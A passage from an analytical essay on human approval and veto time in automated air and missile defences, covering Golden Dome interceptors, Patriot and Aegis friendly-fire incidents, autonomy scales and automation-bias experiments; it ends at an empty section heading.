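A designer could keep the number of interceptors down by making each one faster, but that makes them heavier. Wright examined a constellation of 2,000 interceptors in which each had to reach targets about 510 km away. The satellite carrying the interceptor would weigh 855 kg with no decision time and 2,490 kg with 30 seconds, nearly three times as much, because most of the weight is fuel. If the same 2,000 interceptors were arranged in groups of five spread further apart, each would have to cover 955 km. Even an interceptor that accelerated at 15 times gravity for the whole 100 seconds would travel only about 735 km, so extra fuel could not make up for the decision time.

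The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has estimated the cost of a constellation of this kind. It assumed that engaging ten missiles would take 7,800 satellites, which would account for 60 per cent of the total cost of a national shield, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that the CBO listed how quickly interceptors can be launched among the main factors that determine how many are needed. The CBO also expected each satellite to last about five years. At that rate, maintaining the 20,000 extra interceptors in the American Physical Society's estimate for two decades would mean building 80,000.

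Firing at once is risky, though, because the object might be another type of missile or a deliberate fake. The American Physical Society defines decision time as any time after the first estimate of the missile's path that the defence can use to check the alarm. The definition does not require a person to do the checking, so a system with no decision time leaves no time for software to check either.

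Wright thinks firing an interceptor 45 seconds after a missile's launch would be unwise even if it were possible. Between 30 and 45 seconds, the missile moves less than 10 km in height or distance, which gives the defender little information about what it is or where it is going. The defender might waste the interceptor on something harmless, and the interceptor would need extra fuel to correct its course. After 75 seconds, the missile has travelled about 70 km and the first stage of a solid-fuel missile has burned out, which confirms the type.

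If the software ought to wait until then anyway, an officer could use the same half minute without delaying the shot. That weakens the case for removing her, although it doesn't show that she could do anything useful in the time. Wright notes that the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton seemed to suggest that AI tracking would allow very early firing, and he doubts this would be effective. The American Physical Society's group is slightly more hopeful. It says that better sensors and machine learning might speed up the estimate of the missile's path and the decision to fire, though nobody has yet worked out by how much.

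Some missiles leave too little time even for an automatic defence. To protect Boston from North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18, a defence would have to hit it within 145 seconds of launch. The American Physical Society's group found no safe place at sea or in the air from which even a very fast interceptor, fired automatically, could do that. An attacker could also defeat an automatic defence with missiles that burn out sooner. Wright cites Pentagon studies of boosters that burn out in less than a minute. After 45 seconds for the firing solution and 5 at the end, a one-minute burn would leave the interceptor 10 seconds, in which it could travel about 7 km.

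### What officials have said about Golden Dome

The United States now faces a practical question about whether to pay for decision time. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, that is to include boost-phase interceptors in space. No such interceptors are in service yet. Flight tests begin in 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has said he will not ask for production unless the interceptors prove effective, affordable and possible to build in large numbers. The shield's first big tests focused on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

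Officials at first talked about automation mainly as a way to save staff. In Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), Major General Frank Lozano, the Army's head of missile and space programmes, said that AI-enabled fire control would reduce the number of people needed. He planned to list everything operators do at their terminals, work out the rules behind their decisions and write software to apply them. The software would have to return control to a human at certain "trigger points" where it lacked the authority to decide. He did not identify those points in the interview, so it is unclear whether firing an interceptor would still need human approval.

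That August the Pentagon showed companies slides that included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports that officials did not explain what it would mean in practice. At a concurrent public symposium, Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor, described moving the human "from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop'" and cutting the crew from a dozen people to two, though he was not announcing policy. In February 2026 a Golden Dome official described a more limited role for AI in Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026). She expected it to support decision-makers by quickly presenting options.

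Guetlein has since described a system that could do either. In August 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test*, he said operators would be able to choose how much of the process to automate, "from none to fully automated", and would want more automation as the fight outpaced human speed. As he describes it, the fully automated setting would remove the approval step. The following month he said command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerated.

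Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme, but they object that this describes a slider and doesn't say who moves it or who decides that the threat has accelerated. They want the rules written and rehearsed in advance. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, which can warn the public within seconds of a radar detection, with no person in the chain. The comparison is useful for speed, but a false siren only sends people to a shelter for a while, whereas a false launch warning could send an American interceptor into a Russian satellite launcher. Even a correct interception can have terrible results, because the warhead may survive and fall short of its target. The American Physical Society's group names China, Russia and Canada among the places where a warhead from North Korea might come down.

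A surprise attack is a further problem for the slider, because it would begin while the system was still on its peacetime setting. Guetlein says that the first stage of Golden Dome, due in 2028, gives priority to defending against attacks by rogue states and "coercive decapitation", a surprise strike on the country's leaders. That stage mostly connects existing defences. Those built to hit long-range missiles do so later in flight, so an officer might still have minutes.

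She would not have that long with boost-phase interceptors. If the Space Force buys only enough to cover the launch sites when each interceptor fires after 45 seconds, waiting for approval will leave gaps in the defense on the first day of a war. Keeping a human in the loop in peacetime would require the larger constellation, which Congress would have to fund.

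## Which air and missile defences already fire without approval of each shot?

The choice between human approval and automatic fire is much older than Golden Dome. In the 1970s the US Army briefly deployed Safeguard, a defence against Soviet nuclear missiles. Once someone had given the go-ahead, its computer controlled most of the battle. The Phalanx gun entered service on American warships at the end of that decade, and the Army's Patriot missiles followed in 1984. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) report that at least 89 armed forces operate air defences, and they catalogue 28 systems with automated features. They found that such systems generally have a manual mode, in which an operator authorises each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires at any target within its programmed limits.

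| System | What people set beforehand | If nobody acts | Normal use, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx (ship's gun) | Manual, automatic or standby | Fires only in automatic | Automatic when a missile attack is likely |
| Aegis (ships' missiles) | One of four settings, and rules for which tracks to engage | Fires only in the fourth setting | An officer approves; automatic is available for heavy raids |
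| Patriot (land-based missiles) | Semi-automatic or automatic, defended area, launcher status | Fires only in automatic, with launchers ready | Automatic against ballistic missiles in 1991 and 2003; Air Force approval required afterwards |
| Iron Dome (Israeli anti-rocket missiles) | Which places to protect | Accounts are unclear | An operator accepts or overrides the computer's plan |
| Trophy (Israeli vehicle protection) | On or off | Fires | Automatic |

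Phalanx is a last resort against missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. Its radar picks out a target by course and speed, then tracks both the target and the gun's own bullets and corrects the aim until they meet. It does not check whether an aircraft is friendly. During a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing the practice target, after an officer had given the order to fire too early. Relying on a person to activate the gun also carries risk. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby.

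Bode and Watts quote two descriptions of the Phalanx gun by British officials. In a doctrine publication, the Ministry of Defence wrote that it could destroy incoming rockets automatically within "very limited parameters". But in 2014 a defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that even with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". Either British crews kept the gun in manual mode, or Lord Astor counted switching it to automatic as authorisation, which means approving its shots in advance.

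Aegis is the computer system that connects the radars and missile launchers of American cruisers and destroyers. Paul Scharre describes its four settings in his book *Army of None* (2018). In three, a person has to act before anything launches, although the computer prepares more of the engagement in some than in others. In the fourth, called Auto-Special, Aegis launches interceptors at any tracked object that fits the crew's rules unless somebody intervenes. These rules can refer to speed, height and direction, and different rules can have different settings. A crew might let the ship fire by itself at fast, low objects from the north but require approval for everything else. A separate key-operated switch can block all launches.

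Iron Dome's computer predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground, so commanders decide beforehand which places to defend. It is less clear whether a person must then approve each launch. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that the human role in such systems, where there was one, amounted to "accepting or overriding the computer's plan of action" within seconds. This could mean that the system needs a person's approval to fire or that it fires unless a person overrides it, so the description does not settle the question. In March 2018 Iron Dome launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza, an expensive mistake that hurt nobody.

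Trophy protects a single tank or troop carrier. Small radars cover all sides of the vehicle, and if the computer calculates that an incoming round will hit, a launcher fires a burst of metal at it. A rocket-propelled grenade flying at 300 m/s from 100 m away arrives in a third of a second. That leaves the crew no time to approve each shot, so Trophy fires by itself whenever it is on. The crew can only decide whether to have it on, and might turn it off when friendly infantry are walking beside the vehicle.

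### From the crew's rules to the shot

More is public about Patriot than about most of these systems, largely thanks to John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on it for over 35 years. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system's automatic mode fires unless an operator halts it, while its semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises the engagement.

Suppose a Patriot battery guards an air base. Before any attack, the crew enters the area to defend and the routes where it expects friendly aircraft. The crew sets automatic mode for ballistic missiles and brings the launchers to ready, the status in which they can fire. The software already contains the criteria for telling a missile from an aircraft. An engagement then goes roughly like this:

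1. The radar detects an object. The computer measures its speed, height and path, and classifies it as a ballistic missile because it is falling steeply and very fast.
2. The computer predicts where the missile will land. If that is outside the defended area, nothing happens. Patriot crews in 2003 left six Iraqi missiles alone because of where they were going to fall, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.
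3. If there are several missiles, the computer ranks them by its programmed priorities and assigns launchers.
4. The planned engagement appears on the operator's screen. In semi-automatic mode, the sequence stops here until she approves.
5. In automatic mode, the interceptor launches. She can still abort it in flight. A PAC-3, the newest type in 2003, switches on its own radar seeker near the end and steers into what it detects.

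Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it is mostly all or nothing, with few points where the crew can influence an engagement. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic came from Safeguard. It suited Safeguard, which had to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake. Patriot works lower, in more crowded air, where objects are much easier to confuse.

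When the Army introduced Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it, without approving each shot, in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles were too fast and complicated for an operator to direct. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but none were lost, and the Army left the war confident in automatic mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the dangers and says it had no effect.

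### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* states that the battery had wrongly identified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as Patriot's own.

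Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because it lost power, though it seemed to the crew to be working (FlightGlobal, 2004). The software also defined an anti-radiation missile too loosely, using what the inquiry called "wide classification criteria" (The Register, 2004).

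It is harder to establish whether a person approved the shot. Hawley blames both 2003 shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. But DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) quotes US Central Command's finding that "the Patriot crew fired in perceived self-defense", and the British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules when it misidentified and engaged the jet. FlightGlobal mentions that the system was in "autonomous mode", but connects this with the battery's communications equipment. The term probably meant that the battery was operating independently of its headquarters, not that the computer was launching missiles by itself. It seems likely that someone in the crew approved the shot, relying on the computer's mistaken identification of the jet.

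A newspaper report reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes the firing as a split-second decision by an inexperienced crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, the crew had about a minute to decide, and the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had held fire, because the jet's path was changing. The crew had little time but did not use all of it. Patriot crews had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system.

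Commanders then wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This restored a kind of approval step, but whoever gave the order would be releasing the launchers rather than approving a shot at a particular target.

The arrangement failed on 2 April when, in Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but either he did not know that the batteries would engage ballistic missiles automatically or he forgot in the heat of the moment. The first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent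 missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who had been flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

Central Command gave a different account. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command centre's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile". By that account, the order to bring the battery to launch status was a decision to fire. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at both batteries and the command centre mistook the F/A-18 for the missile, so there was no phantom track.

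Hawley, who later studied the 2003 incidents for the Army, attributes the launch to the system's settings. By his account, a person triggered the shot but nobody approved it. Central Command's account implies that the staff meant to fire, but at a missile that wasn't there. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight, but Hawley considered a reprimand unwarranted.

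In 11 engagements during the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and two allied aircraft. A Patriot radar also targeted an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar.

After White's death the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific authorisation from an Air Force controller for each shot. Hawley points out that getting this authorisation often takes too long against a ballistic missile, and that the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. The troops Patriot protected were lucky that Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire. The restriction was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

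The approval step came back in April, even though ballistic missiles were no slower than in March, because the Air Force had decided it would rather risk a missile getting through than lose another aircraft. That choice was easier because Iraq was firing few missiles. Under heavy bombardment, the Air Force might well have chosen differently.

### Mistakes with a person in the loop

Some of the worst air defence mistakes have happened when a person had to approve the shot. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its captain, Will Rogers, authorised the launch himself, about seven minutes after the airliner took off. His crew had told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. Aegis recordings later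 showed that the aircraft had been climbing and transmitting a civilian code.

The equipment contributed to the crew's errors. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so somebody had to compare altitude readings on a smaller screen. *Machine Failing* (2024) lists the Vincennes and the Patriot losses among accidents partly caused by flaws in software development. Still, the ship's computer held better information about the airliner than the captain had. If the ship had been on Auto-Special with rules written for low, fast anti-ship missiles, a climbing Airbus would probably not have matched them.

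Another captain of an Aegis cruiser made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in December 2024. His ship, USS Gettysburg, was helping protect the carrier Harry S. Truman from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed movement in Yemen. The Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). That night they had answered American air strikes with drones and missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The crew then mistook two Super Hornets returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

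The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists many faults. The ship's IFF system was not working properly, and the sailors on watch did not know. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was also having trouble. The data link that should have shown the positions of friendly aircraft had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. People on the Gettysburg believed all the carrier's aircraft had already landed.

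In this case, the evidence is clear that a human approved the shooting. The investigators held the captain responsible for the "decision to shoot" and called it wrong given the information available to him. In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy also blamed a lack of joint training and said the cruiser lacked "forceful backup", meaning that people aboard did not challenge the captain firmly enough. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. The Navy has since put more than $55 million into correcting Aegis software, including an IFF problem that also affected other ships.

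The approval step gave the captain a chance to catch the error, but the system showed him two missiles and he had little other information. An automatic setting with the same false identification might still have fired at the jets, and might have fired at the third one as well.

The friendly-fire losses of the 2026 Iran war are much weaker evidence about automation, because a pilot may have taken the shots. On 2 March Kuwaiti air defences "mistakenly shot down" three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The phrase "air defences" suggested a ground-based battery, and New Lines' *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* treated the loss as a warning about automation. But the Wall Street Journal reported, as quoted in EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs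 Eagles* (2026), that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles at the American jets. Janes calls this claim uncorroborated. The War Zone could not confirm it either, but thought the damage to one of the aircraft fitted an air-to-air missile.

An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to the preliminary finding in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The United States has now lost at least four fighters to apparent friendly fire in the war, according to Abraham's *Iran war* (2026). So far, none of these losses is a documented case of a ship or battery firing without human approval.

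### A special case or a precedent?

As air defences automated more tasks, their operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it, a job that Bode and Watts call minimal but "impossibly complex". Each step seemed reasonable, but Bode and Watts argue that together the steps created an unspoken norm among armed forces that a diminished human role is acceptable. They argue that this norm undercuts the talks on autonomous weapons that governments have held at the United Nations since 2014.

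They don't limit their criticism to automatic mode. They say control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system picks its targets, know what is happening around them, and can question its output. If Hawley is right, the tactical director in 2003 did not understand how the system picked its targets. The captain of the Gettysburg did not know what was happening around the ship, and those who fired on the Tornado had learned in training not to question the system. In at least two of these cases, the system probably did not fire until a person mistakenly approved the shot.

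This is a strong argument about the quality of human control, but it makes Bode and Watts's cases weak evidence against automatic fire itself. Besides Patriot and the Vincennes, they examine two airliners destroyed by missiles that people fired, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Iran in 2020.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took the opposing view in 2020, even though it wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. It wrote that Iron Dome and Phalanx "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions instead of people, and a human can override them. The campaign also had a tactical reason to say so, since few governments would sign a treaty that outlawed their existing air defences.

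Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but would similarly exempt time-critical defences. The group says systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace why one fired, which is much harder with machine learning. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a human in the loop sometimes makes a system work less well, and gives ship self-defence as an example.

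The argument that these defences are a special case is convincing for Trophy, and mostly for Phalanx. Few friendly objects fly straight at a tank at the speed of a rocket, and a person would not have time to approve the shot. The argument is much less convincing for Patriot, whose criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to include a Tornado jet. The airspace was not clear either, and the Aviation Safety Network lists aircraft routing and airspace control among the factors that the British inquiry blamed. Whether a defence has narrow targets and clear air depends on where an army uses it and against what, so whether the same battery is a special case can change from one night to the next.

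Patriot's history is also the best evidence for Bode and Watts's argument. Its developers took an automatic mode designed for nuclear war at the edge of space and put it into a weapon for much busier skies, partly because the mode was available. The Army advised against using the mode, then relied on it after one apparently successful war. Hawley writes that such systems were supposed to be under "positive human control" for about two decades, but nobody clearly defined that requirement. Officials considered it met even when it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

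But the Air Force reversed the practice within weeks of the first shootdown and kept its restrictions for at least 14 years. Because a commander could suspend the norm after two accidents, it is weaker than Bode and Watts suggest. They acknowledge that accidents have led to some tactical changes, but argue that armed forces have not reconsidered whether to keep adding automation.

There is less evidence that firing without approval of each shot has spread from air defence to other weapons. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, who ran the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, said that American weapons had used some kind of AI for 15 to 20 years and that, at today's speeds, there was "no other answer". He was defending more automation in missile defence, where it was already common. The Pentagon's exemption for local defences covers only weapons that target materiel. An official who cited Phalanx as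 a precedent for a drone that hunts soldiers would have to explain why the exemption should extend to weapons that target people.

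## Can a person with only a veto still stop a mistake?

The Army board that recommended reprimanding the Patriot tactical director in 2003 assumed that someone with the power to abort a missile can be expected to do so in time. Whether that is reasonable depends on how long a veto takes and how often the supervisor notices that one is needed.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a scale in 1978 with ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, reproduce it. In condensed form, with the terms used here added, it looks like this:

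| Level | What the computer does | Where the human is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | In the loop |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few, or only one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request, or when its own rules call for it | Out of the loop |
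| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Out of the loop |

Level 5 requires an officer's approval, and level 6 does not. But the veto window at level 6 can be half a second or half an hour, and an officer with half a second has practically no more chance to stop a mistake than one at level 7.

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) adapted the idea to weapons with a five-level scale, on which a "restricted time to veto" is level 4. Sharkey wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who campaign against autonomous weapons. ICRAC rejects level 4 on the ground that a short veto window reinforces automation bias and leaves no room for doubt. It rejects even level 3, where a program selects the target, although a person must approve it.

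### How long a veto takes

Suppose the warship's defences are in automatic mode, and the software announces that it will engage a track to the north while the officer is talking to a helicopter pilot. To stop the launch, she has to notice the announcement, understand what the track might be, decide whether her doubt justifies risking a missile hit, and press the right button. If she fails at any of these steps or finishes too late, the interceptor launches.

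A simple model shows how much the length of the window matters. Say that she needs a median of 6 seconds for all four steps together. A few of her responses will be very slow, so the model uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, about two thirds of her responses take between 3.6 and 9.9 seconds. The share that arrives within t seconds is

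share in time = Φ(ln(t / 6) / 0.5)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a 5-second window, ln(5 / 6) / 0.5 is −0.36, and 36 per cent of the curve lies below that. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real crew.

If two alerts appear together, she has to deal with the first before she can start on the second, so her response to the second takes as long as both responses combined.

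| Veto window | Single alert: veto arrives in time | Second of two simultaneous alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 8% | almost never |
| 5 s | 36% | under 1% |
| 10 s | 85% | 25% |
| 15 s | 97% | 68% |
| 20 s | 99% | 89% |

A 10-second window looks adequate for one alert but poor for two. If one of two engagements is a mistake and the person with the veto can't tell which to check first, she has a 55 per cent chance of stopping it. Extending the window from 10 to 15 seconds raises her chance of stopping a mistake by 12 percentage points when there is a single alert, and by more than 40 points when the mistake is in the second of two alerts she checks.

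These figures assume that she notices every alert and recognises every mistake. If she overlooks one alert in five, her 85 per cent falls to 68, and even an unlimited window would not raise it above 80. More time also would not help her recognise a mistake if she lacked the information to do so.

### Vetoes in simulated drone missions

Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues compared management by consent with management by exception in two experiments for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Their paper appears in *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, the proceedings edited by Vincenzi (2004). In the first experiment, 16 people each supervised two or four simulated drones. Software marked suspected targets in the drones' photographs and proposed route changes. Under management by exception, the software went ahead after 40 seconds for a photograph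 or 15 seconds for a route unless the operator objected.

The operators nearly always answered before time ran out, so management by exception in effect worked like management by consent. They took about 12 seconds per photograph under both rules, and the choice of rule made no consistent difference to their performance.

In the second experiment, the researchers added shorter limits of 15 seconds for a photograph and 10 for a route. The software acted on its own on 12.4 per cent of the photographs under the shorter limit, compared with 1 per cent under the longer one. Participants worked faster under the shorter limit and rated the work as harder. Ruff and colleagues had expected management by exception to reduce workload, but the shorter limit seems to have increased it, perhaps because the operators knew that a mistake would go through if they were slow.

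If the median in the model were 12 seconds, close to the average in the first experiment, only 4 per cent of vetoes would arrive within 5 seconds and 36 per cent within 10. These percentages are probably too low for a trained officer with a simple screen, since the participants had to check each photograph for wrongly marked objects while doing other tasks. The model also doesn't account for people speeding up when they have to. But each session lasted only 16 minutes, and the researchers thought operators might leave more to the software on longer shifts as their attention faded.

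A 2002 study by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper favoured consent more clearly. According to Cummings and Mitchell's summary, operators with up to four drones performed best and best understood the situation when the system needed their consent to act, but the later work found no such difference.

Cummings and Mitchell ran their own experiment at MIT, this time with simulated weapons. Twelve people each supervised four drones sent to destroy air defences. Three of the twelve had software that armed and fired the weapons automatically after displaying a veto box for up to 30 seconds. The other nine fired by hand, with varying amounts of help in planning. During the mission, participants received messages that certain targets were no longer on the list. A participant who still let a drone attack one of those targets had made the kind of mistake a veto is supposed to stop.

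Across all versions of the software, participants hit one wrong target in the easier session and seven in the harder one. The group with the veto and the group with the least help both hit more wrong targets than the groups with moderate help. Cummings and Mitchell saw signs of automation bias in the veto group, but the people with the least help fired every weapon themselves and had no automatic firing to trust. The full report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), gives a p-value of 0.878 for the effect of the automation level on wrong targets, so the differences could easily be chance. With three people in each group and only eight errors, the experiment could hardly have detected a real difference.

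Participants in the study's veto group correctly cancelled an attack 13 times, but used the veto box only five of those times. The other eight times, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. The researchers took this as a sign that these participants understood the situation. It also suggests that a supervisor may stop more mistakes by changing the plan early than by reacting to a countdown.

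Mitchell and colleagues also recorded why drones had to wait for attention. In the easier session, 63 per cent of the waiting time was because the operator had not noticed that a drone needed attention, and in the harder session the figure was 72 per cent. Only 5 and 11 per cent was because the operator was busy with another drone. The second column of the veto table therefore leaves out the larger problem, at least for this kind of work. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* reports that allowing for waiting times cut the predicted number of drones one person could manage by up to 67 per cent. Even with a highly automated system under management by exception, the number fell by 36 per cent.

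### Do people trust the machine too much?

A supervisor who notices an alert may still accept it without good reason. ICRAC bases its objection to level 3 on another experiment by Cummings, about redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, people whose role was to approve it were significantly less accurate, so the approval step did not protect them from automation bias.

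*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. The researchers then gave them advice, which could be right or wrong, and told them it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants could then change their answer.

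They changed it 23 per cent of the time. Among those who received AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for people with some background, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

However, these percentages count every change of answer, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which aren't a sign of bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, uses a stricter measure from earlier medical research, which counts only the cases where someone gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one.

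In May 2025 researchers gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, meaning they were less likely to follow or reject it inappropriately. That is encouraging, since these cadets are future officers. But fewer than half of those invited took part, and an online test taken for a small amount of course credit is very different from defending a ship under attack. West Point also selects its students, so their training may not be the cause, and the researchers say they cannot prove that it is.

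Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a weapon's software should reduce the number of mistakes that need a veto, but it may also make the supervisor less likely to catch those that remain. If software makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 engagements and a supervisor stops half of them, 5 get through. If better software makes only 4 and she stops one, 3 get through, which is safer overall even though she prevents fewer mistakes.

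### Would a five-second rule help?

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a minimum of five seconds for human decisions, with an exemption for time-critical defences. Operational commanders could waive the rule if the mission required it, but Congress would have to be told, much as it is about covert action and some cyber operations. The group calls five seconds deliberately conservative and accepts that time will not produce good decisions without training and well-designed screens.

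It bases the number on research that it interprets as showing that people need at least about 3 seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, keep improving until about 7 seconds, and gain little after that. It cites a Canadian defence report on aids for telling friend from foe, and a laboratory study by Lu, Coster and de Winter of how long drivers of automated cars need to understand what is happening around them.

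Driving is a reasonable place to look for evidence about attention, because a driver who takes over from a computer also has to understand a scene quickly, but what matters to her is mostly visible on the road. Sharkey imagines a man firing a rifle who looks hostile until somebody looks around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf threatening his goats. Finding the wolf might take much longer than the 7 seconds that might be plenty for counting cars. The driving study therefore gives some support for the claim that 2 seconds is too short, but little for the idea that 7 is enough for an officer.

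The group's military evidence is weaker. The group says the Patriot crew had under 10 seconds in the Tornado shootdown, but the British Ministry of Defence put it at about a minute in its summary. The group also argues that an operator cannot understand and override the machine in an engagement of 10 seconds or less, so it hardly matters whether the weapon is in manual or automatic mode. By that reasoning, a five-second floor is too low.

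It also claims that automation bias grows as time gets shorter. This is plausible, since people in a hurry have less attention to spare for checking, but *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the research as mixed. A 2008 study found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, while a 2022 study found that they relied on it less.

In the model, 36 per cent of vetoes arrive in time when the window is 5 seconds. If two alerts arrive at once and one is a mistake, the officer has an 18 per cent chance of stopping the mistaken one. It matters even more whether the weapon fires or waits for approval when the window ends. Americans for Responsible Innovation says its rule would make semi-autonomous operation the norm, which implies that a weapon would wait. But the proposed rule sets only a minimum time, so a weapon that announced a target, waited five seconds and fired without approval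 would arguably comply.

A pause can prevent a mistake even if nobody uses it, because the radar keeps collecting information. It probably would have done so in the Tornado case. But programmers could build in such a pause without a law about human decisions, and calling it human judgment would be misleading.

The exemption for time-critical defences also removes most of the cases in which an incoming weapon sets the deadline. It leaves mainly those in which a force sets its own pace or hunts a target that may move. A five-second delay would do such a force very little harm, but a 30-second delay would often do little more, and in the model 30 seconds is enough for about 99 per cent of second alerts. The strongest argument for a delay as short as five seconds is political, because the Pentagon would resist a longer one more strongly.

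### Fewer alerts, training and safe silence

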